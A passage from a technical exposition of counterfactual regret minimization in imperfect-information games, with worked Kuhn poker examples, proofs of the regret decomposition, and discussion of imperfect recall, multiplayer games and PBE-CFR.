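w(I) ≥ r(I,a) + Σ w(I′) for every set I and action a,

where the sum covers the sets that can come next after a. To see why this is useful, multiply each inequality by x(I,a) and add them all up. The flow rule makes the w terms for later sets cancel, and what remains is that the sum over the first sets is at least player 1's expected payoff. Any w that satisfies the inequalities therefore puts a ceiling on what he can earn.

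Working backward from the last information sets and giving each w(I) the largest right-hand side among its actions produces the lowest ceiling. This is the same backward induction as before, so the dual variables are the counterfactual values of a best response. They may not be unique at sets the best response avoids. For example, against the coin-tossing player 2, betting a Queen is worth 1/6 and checking is worth at most 0, so a solver could return any value from 0 to 1/6 for the later decision with the Queen without changing the total. The true counterfactual value is the smallest of these, 0.

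Player 2's sequence probabilities also enter each r(I,a) linearly, so she can treat them as further unknowns in the dual and choose them to make the ceiling as low as possible. This gives a single linear program whose solution is an equilibrium strategy for her. In Kuhn poker, its three first-set variables take the values −1/3, −1/9 and 7/18 in the last column of the table. The mirror-image program gives player 1's strategy. In November 2026, Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* reported OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The algorithm implies that a computer can find an exact equilibrium this way in a number of arithmetic steps polynomial in the size of the game tree, however many digits the payoffs and probabilities have.

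### An opponent who changes every round

Repeated play avoids solving the whole program at once, but player 2's strategy now differs from round to round. After T rounds, finding the best fixed strategy in hindsight is no harder than before, because player 1 can add up each constant r(I,a) over the rounds and work backwards through the totals. But he must choose his strategies before he knows those totals. The value he can compute after round t, vᵗ(I,a), assumes that he follows his round-t strategy at later decisions, and that strategy may have been poor.

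Zinkevich and colleagues proved that these flawed values are good enough. Let

R(I,a) = (1/T) × Σ [ vᵗ(I,a) − vᵗ(I) ]

be the average counterfactual regret for not having played a at I, and let R⁺(I) be the largest R(I,a) at that set, or zero if they are all negative. Their theorem is

R₁ ≤ Σ R⁺(I),

where R₁ is player 1's average regret for the whole game and the sum covers all his information sets. If he drives every term on the right towards zero, his overall regret has to follow.

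The proof, in the full version by Zinkevich and colleagues, uses a quantity between the two, the full counterfactual regret F(I). F(I) is the most player 1 could have gained per round, in counterfactual value at I, by following one fixed plan at I and at every later set. R(I,a) measures the gain from changing only the action at I and keeping each round's later play the same.

Suppose the fixed plan takes action a at I. Its gain in round t splits into two parts,

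[ vᵗ(I,a) − vᵗ(I) ] + Σ [ plan's value at I′ − vᵗ(I′) ],

where the sum covers the sets that can follow a. Endings that come before player 1's next decision are the same under the plan as under his round-t strategy, so they drop out of the second part. Averaged over the rounds, the first part is R(I,a), and each term of the second is at most F(I′). This gives the first lemma,

F(I) ≤ max over a of R(I,a) + Σ F⁺(I′),

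where F⁺ is F with negative values replaced by zero and the sum now covers every set that can follow I after any action. Without that replacement, a negative F at a set the plan never visits could push the right-hand side too low.

This step is the first to use perfect recall, which guarantees that different actions at I lead to different later sets. If player 1 forgot whether he had bet or checked, one later set could follow both actions. Its value would then mix payoffs from both actions, and the split above would fail.

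The proof of the second lemma applies the first lemma repeatedly, working backward from the sets with nothing after them. At those sets, F⁺(I) is at most R⁺(I). At any earlier set, F⁺(I) is at most the sum of R⁺ over I and all the sets that can come later. The proof uses perfect recall a second time here, to ensure that the sets following one I′ never overlap with those following another, so each R⁺ appears in the sum only once.

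If player 1 makes the first move of the game, and so has a single first set, F at that set is his overall regret and the theorem follows. Otherwise, as in Kuhn poker, where the deal comes first, Zinkevich and colleagues add an imaginary decision at the start with only one action. Player 1 can have no regret there, so the added decision contributes nothing to the sum.

One round of Kuhn poker in which both players choose their actions by coin toss is enough to test the theorem. Player 1 earned 1/8 and a best response would have earned 1/2, so his regret is 3/8. His counterfactual regrets are 1/8 at each of the three opening decisions. When he faces a bet, they are 1/12 with the Jack, 1/12 with the Queen and 1/4 with the King. The total is 19/24, which is above 3/8. The bound is loose because it counts his regret at all six information sets, although a player who bets every card would never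 face a bet after a check.

When a player holds the King, the regrets for each choice add up to the regret for the whole plan. Checking at the start has a regret of −1/8, so it looks like a mistake. Calling later has a regret of 1/4. Checking and then calling would have gained the player −1/8 + 1/4 = 1/8, the same as betting at the start.

### Why the weights cannot be dropped

The first lemma works because v(I′) has the same weight in the split at I as in the regret at I′. Without the weights, the totals can favour the wrong action, as they did in the two rounds with the Queen earlier, and playing more rounds may not help.

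Suppose that chance and player 2 bring play to I with probability 0.9 in every odd round, where action L earns 1 more than action R, and with probability 0.1 in every even round, where R earns 3 more than L. For a player who always heads for I, choosing L is better by

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6

over each pair of rounds. The unweighted comparison is 1 − 3 = −2, so a player who tracked it would settle on R. If he always heads for I, that costs him 0.3 per round on average, and his overall regret never approaches zero.

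### Regret matching

Player 1 still needs a rule that makes the regret at a single information set shrink, whatever player 2 does. Zinkevich and colleagues use regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to its positive regret:

σ₁(I,a) in round T + 1 = R⁺(I,a) / Σ R⁺(I,b),

where R⁺(I,a) is R(I,a) or zero, whichever is larger, and the sum runs over all actions b at I. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses uniformly at random.

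They derive its guarantee from Blackwell's approachability theorem, but a direct proof takes only a few lines. Keep a running total D(a) of the counterfactual regret for each action at I, and let S be the sum of the squares of the positive totals. In the next round each total changes by d(a) = v(I,a) − v(I), and S grows by at most

2 × Σ D⁺(a) × d(a) + Σ d(a)².

The first sum is zero. Regret matching makes the action probabilities proportional to D⁺(a), and v(I) is the average of the action values under those same probabilities, so the differences from the average cancel. (If there are no positive totals, every D⁺(a) is zero anyway.) Let Δ be the gap between the player's largest and smallest payoffs. No d(a) is larger than Δ in size, so with A actions S grows by at most A × Δ² per round. After T rounds, no total can exceed Δ × √(A × T). Dividing by T gives

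R(I,a) ≤ Δ × √A / √T.

Nothing in this argument assumes that player 2 plays well, or even that she follows a pattern.

### The CFR loop

CFR runs regret matching at every information set of both players. Each round has four steps:

1. Pass through the tree with both players' current strategies and compute v(I,a) and v(I) for every information set.
2. Add v(I,a) − v(I) to the running regret total for each action.
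3. Multiply the current action probabilities at each set by the player's own probability of reaching it, and add the results to a second running total.
4. Use regret matching to set the strategies for the next round.

After the last round, the program rescales the second totals at each information set so that they add up to 1. The results are the average strategies, which approach equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. The program needs to store only two numbers for each action at each information set.

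In the first round of Kuhn poker there are no regrets yet, so both players toss coins and the values are those in the earlier tables. With the Queen facing a bet, the regret is 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, so in round two player 1 will always call. His opening decision with the Queen develops as follows:

| | Bet | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Round one: probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Round one: value | 1/6 | −1/12 |
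| Round one: regret | 1/8 | −1/8 |
| Round two: probability | 1 | 0 |
| Round two: value | −1/6 | 0 |
| Round two: regret | 0 | 1/6 |
| Regret total after two rounds | 1/8 | 1/24 |
| Round three: probability | 3/4 | 1/4 |

After round one, betting every Queen looks right for player 1, but player 2 has updated her strategy at the same time. In round two she folds every Jack to a bet and calls with every King, so betting a Queen wins one chip from the Jack and loses two to the King. If he checks, she always bets, and he breaks even by calling. The new regrets move him part of the way back towards checking, which is how he plays every Queen in Kuhn's solution.

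Player 1 bets every Queen in round two, so his own probability of checking a Queen and then facing a bet is zero. Step 2 still updates his regrets at that decision, using values of −1/3 for folding and 0 for calling, but step 3 adds nothing to his average strategy there. After two rounds, that average is still the even split between folding and calling from round one, even though his current strategy always calls.

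### How many rounds the proof requires

Combining the theorem with the guarantee for regret matching gives the bound of Zinkevich and colleagues,

R₁ ≤ Δ × n × √A / √T,

where n is the number of player 1's information sets and A is now the largest number of actions at any of them. In Kuhn poker payoffs run from −2 to 2, so Δ = 4, and each player has six sets with two actions each. To guarantee an average regret of at most 0.01, T must satisfy

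4 × 6 × √2 / √T ≤ 0.01,

which works out at 11.52 million rounds. The same number guarantees an exploitability of at most 0.01, since that is the average of the two players' regrets. Halving the target, or doubling the number of information sets, would quadruple the number of rounds.

This worst-case figure is far above what programs need in practice, and part of the excess is easy to remove. The bound allows for a regret as large as the full payoff range at every information set, but counterfactual values are weighted by the probability that chance brings play there. In Kuhn poker that probability is 1/3 at each of player 1's six sets, because he must have been dealt a particular card. Replacing Δ with Δ/3 at all six sets reduces the number of rounds required by a factor of nine, to 1.28 million.

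In larger poker games the saving can be enormous. Programs for these games often group similar hands into classes and play all the hands in a class alike. Finer classes give a better approximation of the real game but create more information sets, and under the general bound this would mean many more rounds. But betting in poker is public, so Zinkevich and colleagues could group the information sets by the bets made so far. For any one sequence of bets, the chance probabilities of the different card classes add up to 1. Summing the local bounds then gives

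R₁ ≤ (Δ/√T) × Σ √A(B),

where the sum runs over the betting sequences B at which player 1 must act and A(B) is the number of actions he has there. The number of card classes has dropped out. In Kuhn poker there are two such sequences, the opening and a bet after a check, and the formula gives the same 1.28 million rounds. It would give that figure for a deck of a thousand cards too, although each round would take longer because the tree would be much bigger.

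Zinkevich and colleagues explain the result by imagining n separate learners, each with the same bound on its regret. Their average regret has that bound too, however large n is. Splitting hands into more classes is similar, with each class weighted by how often its cards come up.

### Other ways to learn at each decision

The decomposition theorem works with any rule that drives the regret at each information set towards zero, not only regret matching. Lisý lists several such rules. One of them, Hedge, gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of a step size times the action's total value so far. Waugh and Bagnell note that Hedge has a slightly better theoretical guarantee than regret matching, but exponentials take longer to compute and the step size can be hard to choose. Hedge does not need to subtract v(I), because subtracting the same number from every action's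 total leaves the probabilities unchanged.

*Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) extends the theorem to cases where the player must choose his action probabilities from a restricted convex set, for instance because he must bluff at least one time in twenty. It also allows his losses to be convex rather than linear functions of those probabilities, as when he is penalized more the further he strays from a reference strategy. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm prove that a weighted sum of local regrets still bounds the overall regret. They consider their proof simpler than earlier ones because it derives the decomposition directly.

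Their follow-up, *Regret Circuits* (2018), treats each local learner as a black box and gives rules for combining them into a learner for a larger problem. Applying these rules from the end of the game backwards produces CFR. Where player 1 observes something, such as his card, the learners for the possible continuations run side by side. Where he acts, a new local learner sets the probability of each continuation. *Stable-Predictive Optimistic Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) uses the same bottom-up construction to work out what each local learner must do for the whole to learn faster.

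### CFR as a gradient method

Waugh and Bagnell connect CFR with a different approach, which finds an equilibrium by minimising a function. The function gives the amount player 2 would win by best-responding to each strategy of player 1. It is convex in player 1's sequence probabilities, and its lowest point is an equilibrium strategy. It has kinks where player 2's best response switches. At any point, her best response supplies a subgradient, which serves as a slope at a kink. Methods that use only such slopes are called first-order methods.

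Dual averaging keeps a running average of the slopes seen so far and picks the strategy that does best against that average, with a penalty that keeps the strategy from jumping to an extreme. Waugh and Bagnell prove that, at a single decision, Hedge and regret matching are both dual averaging with particular penalties and step sizes.

Over a whole game tree, CFR matches dual averaging only approximately. Dual averaging evaluates later decisions by pairing the player's current strategy with the opponent's average strategy, while CFR adds up values from earlier rounds, each computed with that round's strategies. Waugh and Bagnell argue that low regret keeps the two close, and conclude that CFR is roughly a smoothed form of fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the average of the other's past strategies. This means that CFR's regret totals approximate how well each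 action does against the opponent's average strategy. A program that starts with a reasonable guess at the equilibrium can use it to fill in those totals before the first round.

The comparison also suggests why CFR converges faster than its bound guarantees. First-order methods can reach an error proportional to 1/T on smooth functions, but in general only 1/√T on functions with kinks. When two regret-matching players face each other, each changes strategy gradually, so neither faces the kinks that a best-responding opponent creates by switching suddenly. This explanation is not a proof, because the function each player faces also changes from round to round. Waugh and Bagnell have some evidence for it from CFR-BR, a variant in which the opponent plays an exact best response every round, which restores the kinks. CFR-BR's progress is more erratic and closer to the theoretical bound.

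## Counterexamples from forgetting, extra players and unreached decisions

The proof that local regrets bound overall regret requires perfect recall, and the step from low regret to equilibrium requires a two-player zero-sum game. Even when both conditions hold, the theory guarantees little about how a player behaves at decisions that her opponent never lets her reach. A few very small games show what goes wrong in each of these three cases and which repairs work.

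### The absent-minded driver

In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a driver on a road with two exits that look the same. His payoff is 0 if he takes the first exit, 4 if he takes the second and 1 if he drives past both. When he comes to an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Both exits therefore belong to one information set, and his strategy is a single number c, the probability that he continues at each exit.

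He reaches the second exit and takes it with probability c(1 − c), and passes both with probability c². His expected payoff is

4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c²,

which is largest at c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always exiting pays 0 and always continuing pays 1. A lottery between those two plans, drawn once before the trip, cannot pay more than 1 either, so without perfect recall Kuhn's equivalence between mixed and behavioural strategies fails.

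Now suppose he uses counterfactual values. These leave out his own moves, and the game has no opponent or chance moves, so both exits have weight 1. Exiting is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second, a total of 4. Continuing is worth 4(1 − c) + c = 4 − 3c at the first and 1 at the second, a total of 5 − 3c. The two totals are equal at c = 1/3, which gives him an expected payoff of 1, the same as never exiting.

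If he keeps his own reach probability, the second exit has weight c instead of 1. Exiting is then worth 4c and continuing is worth (4 − 3c) + c = 4 − 2c. The two are equal at c = 2/3, which is the best strategy.

Under perfect recall, leaving out a player's own factor is harmless because it is the same throughout an information set. But the driver's own factor is 1 at the first exit and c at the second. Setting both to 1 gives too much weight to the second exit, where exiting has the highest payoff, so he exits too often. The usual reading of the counterfactual value, that the player does everything he can to reach the set, also stops making sense. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* whether such a player is trying to reach the set once or several times.

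Piccione and Rubinstein were interested in a different puzzle. At c = 2/3 the two exits have weights 1 and 2/3, so on arriving at an exit the driver should believe with probability 3/5 that it is the first. If he now picks a new c to use at this exit and any later one, he maximises

3/5 × (4c − 3c²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3c),

and the answer is c = 1/3. (That this matches the counterfactual answer is a coincidence.) He seems to have a reason to abandon his plan, although he has learned nothing that he did not expect when he set out.

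One solution lets the driver consider changing only his present choice, because acting differently at this exit does not cause him to act differently at the other. This reasoning follows causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects. Tewolde and colleagues look for strategies at which no such one-off change helps. The gain from switching to an action once, with each history weighted by its full reach probability, equals the slope of the expected payoff as the strategy shifts toward that action. For the driver, continuing beats exiting by 4 − 6c, which is the derivative of his expected payoff, 4c − 3c², and is zero at c = 2/3.

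### Forgetting an earlier choice

The driver meets the same decision twice, but ordinary forgetting is enough to break CFR. Suppose a player chooses left or right, forgets which, and then chooses up or down. His payoffs are:

| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 1 |
| Right | −3 | 0 |

His second information set contains one history that began with left and one that began with right. The weights leave out his own action probabilities, so both histories have weight 1, which makes up worth 2 − 3 = −1 and down worth 1 + 0 = 1. In round one he plays each action with probability 1/2, and CFR records positive regret for not playing left and for not playing down. From round two on he always plays left and then down, which earns 1. Under these weights, changing either action alone would lower its value, so his average regret at both sets shrinks to zero. But left followed by up would have earned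 2 every time, so his overall regret stays close to 1 per round and the decomposition theorem fails.

If the weights also include the player's own action probabilities, the history that began with right has weight zero once he always plays left. Up is then worth 2 and down 1, so he finds the better plan.

This repair doesn't always find the best strategy. If left-up pays 1, right-down pays 3 and the other two combinations pay nothing, a player who has settled on left and up can gain only by changing both choices together. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known efficient method can decide whether a forgetful player can reach a target payoff, even if the method may ignore shortfalls below a fixed size.

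CFR does keep a guarantee when the things a player forgets hardly matter. In 2012 Marc Lanctot and colleagues compared a forgetful game with a version in which the player remembers everything, so that each merged information set splits into several. Take any two of these smaller sets. Their condition requires a way to pair the endings that follow one with the endings that follow the other, so that:

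- the player's payoffs in one set are a fixed multiple of those in the other;
- the chance probabilities are also a fixed multiple;
- the other players' moves are the same in both endings of a pair, and so are the player's own moves from that point on.

In such games, CFR's average regret still goes to zero. If the payoffs match only roughly, the game is called "skew well-formed", and the regret bound gains a term that grows with the mismatch. The left-right game fails the condition because 2 and 1 are not a multiple of −3 and 0. The driver's game also fails it, because three endings can follow the first exit and only two can follow the second.

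Tewolde and colleagues describe these exceptions as narrow, although CFR has also worked in somewhat looser cases. Gibson built poker programs that forgot how they had classified their cards in earlier betting rounds. This broke his assumption of perfect recall, but he reported that it seemed to work well in practice.

### Tests on problems with forgetting

For problems where forgetting can't be eliminated by design, Tewolde and colleagues use regret matching without CFR. They apply it at each information set to the slopes described above, which include the player's own reach, and take the final strategy instead of the average.

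They tested this on 61 problems of three kinds. In the first kind, an agent cannot distinguish a test from real use and may face several tests before anyone deploys it, so its position is much like the driver's. In the second, a searcher looks for suitable candidates in a network and, for privacy, must forget every unsuitable one it examines. The third kind consisted of random trees, the largest with about 23 million nodes.

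| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best payoff found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, a commercial solver | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive gradient method | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching, negative totals reset to zero | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Regret matching needs no tuning, but the researchers used the best of four step sizes for gradient descent and the best of 27 settings for AMSGrad. On a testing problem with four million nodes, regret matching with resets took seven minutes and gradient descent took 45. AMSGrad still converged on more problems than any other method, so the large speed advantage the researchers report is mostly over plain gradient descent.

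Regret matching can also converge to a strategy that isn't the best one. On a random tree with 24,000 nodes, it settled on a strategy with a payoff of 0.66, while Gurobi found one worth 0.72 before it ran out of time. Tewolde and colleagues report a later proof that a version of regret matching with resets converges to points where no small change helps, and that regret matching without resets can take exponentially long.

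### What low regret means with more players

With perfect recall, the bound on each player's regret holds for any number of players and any payoffs, because it doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. But outside two-player zero-sum games, low regret does not guarantee that the average strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

A weaker guarantee still holds. A moderator could pick one of the T past rounds at random and tell each player to use their strategy from that round. If every player's average regret is at most ε, no player can gain more than ε by ignoring the moderator and committing to a fixed strategy in advance. As ε goes to zero, this joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

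The moderator keeps together strategies that the players used in the same round, and averaging each player's strategies separately loses that link. Suppose two players each earn 4 if they choose the same colour, red or blue, and 0 if they choose different colours. Player 1 also has a safe option that pays both of them 3. If both play red in odd rounds and blue in even rounds, they earn 4 every time and have no regret. But each player's average strategy is to choose each colour half the time. If they did that independently, they would match half the time and earn 2 on average, and player 1 would do better with the safe option whatever player 2 did. Gibson gives a similar example, in which play without regret averages out to a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that earns less than some other strategy whatever the other players do.

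Even the joint play can contain obvious mistakes. In another of Gibson's examples, player 2 always earns nothing, and player 1's payoffs are:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 | 1 |

The moderator recommends (A, a) half the time, (B, b) a quarter of the time, and (C, b) a quarter of the time. Player 1 gets 5/4 on average by obeying. If he committed to one action in advance, he would get at most 1, by always playing B. So this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, although C always gives him 1 less than B. He would gain by refusing to play C when told to, but under the definition he can only opt out before he hears the recommendation.

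### Dominated actions and nearly zero-sum games

Gibson wanted to know why CFR did well in three-player poker, where no equilibrium theorem applied. He proved that under certain conditions CFR stops taking strictly dominated actions, which he defined with counterfactual values. An action at I is strictly dominated if some strategy guarantees a higher counterfactual value at I than any strategy that takes the action, whatever the other players do, as long as they sometimes let play reach I.

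In Kuhn poker, player 2 makes such a mistake if she calls a bet with a Jack or folds to one with a King. Once she stops doing either, betting a Queen becomes a mistake for player 1, because he wins 1 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, an average of −1/2. If he instead checks and calls a bet two times in three, he averages exactly 1 against the Jack, however often she bluffs, and loses at most 5/3 on average against the King, so his overall average is −1/3 at worst. Gibson calls an action iteratively dominated if, like this bet, it becomes dominated only after other actions are removed.

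Gibson proved that the running regret total for such an action eventually becomes negative and stays there, after which regret matching can play the action only when no action at that set has a positive total. The theorem requires the other players to reach the sets involved with at least some fixed probability in at least some fixed share of the rounds. If rounds in which some set has no positive total also become rare, the probability that the average strategy reaches the action's set and takes the action goes to zero. Gibson couldn't prove that such rounds become rare, but he found that sets without a positive total came up less and less often in two simplified versions of three-player Texas hold'em.

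A companion theorem covers whole strategies that are dominated, but only for the strategies played in each round. It does not extend to their average, and the game with the colours shows why it could not. Gibson therefore recommended using the current strategy in games with three or more players and not storing the average, which halves the memory CFR needs.

Gibson ran a small tournament in Kuhn poker to see how much avoiding these mistakes helps. One entrant avoided every iteratively dominated action and otherwise chose at random. It broke even against three equilibrium strategies but won more than they did from the weakest entrants, which gave it the highest overall winnings, 43 thousandths of a chip per hand against 33 to 36 for the equilibrium players. But Kuhn poker is a favourable case, since eliminating dominated actions settles most of its decisions. Gibson left open how much his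 theorems explain in a game as large as three-player hold'em.

In a two-player game whose payoffs always add up to within δ of zero, the average strategies form a 2(ε + δ)-equilibrium if each player's average regret is at most ε. The proof follows the one for zero-sum games, but adds δ to the bound each time it replaces one player's payoff with the negative of the other's.

He tried this on a shortened version of two-player hold'em in which the winner received a bonus. With a 7% bonus, the theorem's upper bound on a player's gain from deviating is 1.12 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger forced bet). CFR came far closer to equilibrium than this bound guarantees. He tried adjustments of up to 35%, and only one of the altered games clearly failed to approach an exact equilibrium.

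### Comparing play with richer alternatives

So far, regret has measured how much better a player would have done with a single fixed strategy. A stricter test measures how much the player would have gained by systematically changing the strategies actually used, for example by playing B whenever the moderator said C. That change would have revealed the flaw in Gibson's example.

*Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2021) calls such an alteration a deviation and classifies deviations by what they change. A counterfactual deviation plays to reach one target information set, changes the action there, and then returns to the original strategy. CFR's local regrets measure the gain from this kind of deviation. An action deviation changes the action at one set and leaves the player's earlier moves unchanged.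 To guard against action deviations, CFR has to multiply each counterfactual regret by the player's own probability of reaching the set, which turns the counterfactual values into trajectory Q-values.

Morrill and colleagues' algorithm, extensive-form regret minimization (EFR), guards against many kinds of deviation at once. At each information set, it keeps several regret totals, each weighted by the probability that the player's strategy made a particular series of earlier moves. When restricted to counterfactual deviations, EFR reduces to CFR. Deviations in the strongest family they consider practical can follow the original strategy for a while, depart from it for several moves and then return, and both switches can depend on the action the strategy originally intended.

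With richer families of deviations, average regret still falls in proportion to 1/√T, but the constant is larger and each round takes longer. For a player with 100 information sets of two actions each, at most ten decisions deep, Morrill and colleagues' formulas give roughly 200 counterfactual deviations and 8,000 of the strongest practical kind. If deviations could depend on everything remembered along the way, there would be about 400,000.

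The original version of the paper claimed that a player with no profitable counterfactual deviation also has no profitable fixed strategy. Revan MacQueen found a counterexample in 2022, and Morrill and colleagues corrected the claim. To see how it can fail, suppose that changing a first move lowers the player's expected payoff by 3. Chance then leads to one of two later decisions, and a further change at each adds 2 to the expected payoff, with the chance probabilities already included. Changing the first move and only one later decision lowers the expected payoff by 1, while changing all three raises it by 1.

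The corrected claim requires observable sequential rationality, meaning that the player also has no profitable deviation when the comparison starts at a later information set and still uses the counterfactual weights. The example fails this condition because the player could gain 2 by deviating from either later decision onward. CFR meets the condition in the long run because it drives regret down at every information set, so the mistake did not affect CFR's guarantee.

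In tests on nine small games, learners usually scored higher with stronger deviations. In Sheriff, a game of smuggling and bribery, when opponents replayed a fixed series of strategies, a learner averaged 0.48 points with counterfactual deviations, 0.82 with the strongest practical family and 0.91 with the full set. The advantage mostly disappeared when the opponents were also learning. The scores in Sheriff were then 0.34, 0.38 and 0.38, and in a three-player card game learners did slightly worse with the practical family than with plain counterfactual deviations.

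All these results describe what a group of players did together. Gibson points out that it is unclear how a player should use a correlated equilibrium in a new game with new opponents and no moderator.

### Decisions that nobody reaches

Even in a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, regret totals stop changing at information sets the opponent never lets play reach, because every counterfactual value there is zero. This is why Gibson needed his condition on how often opponents reach an information set.

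Suppose player 1 can either end a game immediately, with no chips changing hands, or let player 2 move. Player 2 can then take 1 chip from player 1 or go on to a second decision of her own, where one action wins her 5 chips and the other loses her 5. She should go on and win the 5 chips.

In CFR's first round, both players choose between their actions with equal probability at every decision. Continuing is worth 0 to player 2 on average, because she picks the wrong final action half the time, so taking the chip, which is worth 1, looks better. Player 1 loses half a chip on average when he lets her move, so from round two on he always ends the game immediately. Player 2 has by then learned which final action wins, which makes continuing worth 5 to her. But her first decision now has counterfactual reach zero, so her regrets there no longer change and her strategy remains to take the chip.

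The average strategies still approach a Nash equilibrium, since player 1 can't do better than 0. Player 2's mistake hurts her only if player 1 accidentally lets her move.

If player 1 had kept letting her move now and then, she would have corrected herself. Her own strategy would still have avoided her final decision, but that decision's counterfactual value would have stayed positive, so her regret for not going on would have grown in every round in which player 1 let her move.

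One repair is to require every action to keep a small minimum probability. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm's extension of the decomposition theorem allows this. If player 1 has to let player 2 move at least one time in a hundred, player 2's regret for going on rises by 0.04 in each round after the first. That regret starts at −0.25 and becomes positive after seven of these rounds, so player 2 begins to switch to going on. Once player 2 has learned to win 5, player 1 loses an average of 0.05 chips per game because of the rule.

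### Beliefs in place of reach weights

Player 2 lacks what economists call sequential rationality. A player's strategy is sequentially rational if, at every information set, reached or not, it is a best reply to the others' strategies given the player's beliefs about which history has occurred. Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982 for pairs of strategies and beliefs, requires this property. Observable sequential rationality is weaker because its counterfactual weights are zero wherever the other players' strategies never lead, so mistakes there don't count. The difference matters for programs that recompute part of a game during play, since a real opponent may well make the move that equilibrium play rules out.

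Sequential rationality requires beliefs even at information sets that play reaches with probability zero, where Bayes' rule is undefined. Kreps and Wilson defined these beliefs as limits of the beliefs that arise when every player makes every move with some small probability. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, consider that condition hard to check and use a weaker one that Giacomo Bonanno proposed in 2011. Bonanno's condition ranks histories by plausibility. A move that a strategy makes with positive probability leaves a history as plausible as before, and any other move makes it less plausible. A player may assign positive probability only to the most plausible histories in an information set, and must follow Bayes' rule at sets that play reaches with positive probability.

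Their algorithm, PBE-CFR, runs regret matching with these beliefs in place of counterfactual reach. An action's value is then its expected payoff under those beliefs, which equals the Q-value at information sets that play reaches. After each round, the algorithm updates the beliefs by Bayes' rule where it can, and elsewhere divides belief equally among the most plausible histories. It also takes a plain average of the strategies, without weighting each round by the player's own probability of reaching the set.

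This works in the game that player 1 ends immediately. Player 2's first information set contains a single history, so she always assigns that history probability 1. Going on has a regret of 4 in round two. She goes on with probability 7/8 in round three and always goes on after that.

Dividing belief equally has a drawback at decisions that go unreached only because of the player's own strategy. Suppose player 1 bets every Queen, and player 2 would respond to a check by betting every King and one Jack in three. If player 1 checks a Queen and faces a bet, PBE-CFR treats the King and the Jack as equally likely, so it values calling one chip above folding. CFR makes the better comparison here because counterfactual reach gives the King three times the weight of the Jack, which makes the two actions tie.

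### The theorem and the measurements

Konicki and colleagues state that in two-player zero-sum games, PBE-CFR converges to strategies and beliefs that satisfy sequential rationality at every information set. They bound the regret at each set after T rounds by Δ × A/√T, where Δ is the range of the player's payoffs and A is the number of actions at that set.

The proof first bounds the average of the regrets from the separate rounds. The next step, justified "by definition", is that the regret of the average strategy under the final beliefs is no larger. The earlier two-round example, in which player 1 faced a bet with the Queen, shows that this doesn't follow. PBE-CFR adds up Q-values, and calling had a lower total than folding, so a player who folded both times would have no regret. But against player 2's average bluffing rate of 3/8, Bayes' rule gives a belief of 3/11 in the Jack. Calling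 then loses 10/11 on average and folding loses 1, so the same player would gain 1/11 by calling.

Those two rounds are invented, and PBE-CFR may never produce anything like them in self-play. The theorem could still be true, but proving it requires an argument specific to the strategies the algorithm generates.

The experiments measured the quantity in question directly. Konicki and colleagues ran PBE-CFR on about 2,000 games derived from two versions of the card game Goofspiel, with hidden chance events and payoffs of around 10. For each result they recorded the largest gain available from changing one action at one information set, given the final strategies and beliefs. The averages were:

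| Rounds | Four-action version | Five-action version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

These gains are about a thousandth of the typical payoff, which is small enough for most purposes. But when the number of rounds rises tenfold, they fall by only 30% and 15%, whereas a regret proportional to 1/√T would fall by 68%. We would expect this if adding up regrets without reach weights leaves an error that longer runs don't remove. However, the payoffs in these games don't sum to zero, so the theorem doesn't cover them and the levelling off may have another cause. Testing zero-sum games with many more rounds would help separate these explanations.

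PBE-CFR took somewhat longer than CFR, but its running times were of the same order of magnitude. Konicki and colleagues also used both algorithms inside a larger method that builds a simplified model of a game from simulations and keeps extending it. PBE-CFR mostly led to better models of a Goofspiel variant. In a bargaining game, neither algorithm had a clear advantage, probably because most information sets contained a single history, so the players had nothing to form beliefs about.

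## Experiments with exact values on games small enough to measure

The general bound on CFR's regret guarantees very little in practice. After 1,000 rounds of Kuhn poker, it allows an exploitability of up to 1.07 chips per hand, more than the 0.46 for players who choose at random. Li and Huang (2026) ran those 1,000 rounds in *GPU-CFR* and measured 0.013. To find out how fast a method is, researchers run it on a game small enough to compute exact best responses, then plot exploitability against rounds or time. Nearly all the methods they compare use the same counterfactual values but differ in the rule that turns those values into the next round's strategy.

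### Poker abstractions in 2007

Zinkevich and colleagues first tested CFR on two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet. The full game has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ histories, so they grouped similar hands into classes. They ranked hands by the expected square of the probability of winning after all the cards are dealt. Squaring favours hands whose chance of winning could still change a lot. A hand that always ends up with an even chance of winning scores 0.25, while one that is equally likely to end up a certain win or a certain loss scores 0.5.

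In each round the program dealt one random sequence of card classes to each player instead of working through every deal. In the largest version, a round visited only 18,496 of the 1.65 trillion histories, and one processor core completed about 750 rounds a second. Zinkevich and colleagues reported these results, with exploitability in thousandths of a small bet per hand (the small bet is the fixed bet in the first two betting rounds):

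| Card classes per betting round | Histories | Rounds | Hours | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.45 billion | 100 million | 33 | 3.4 |
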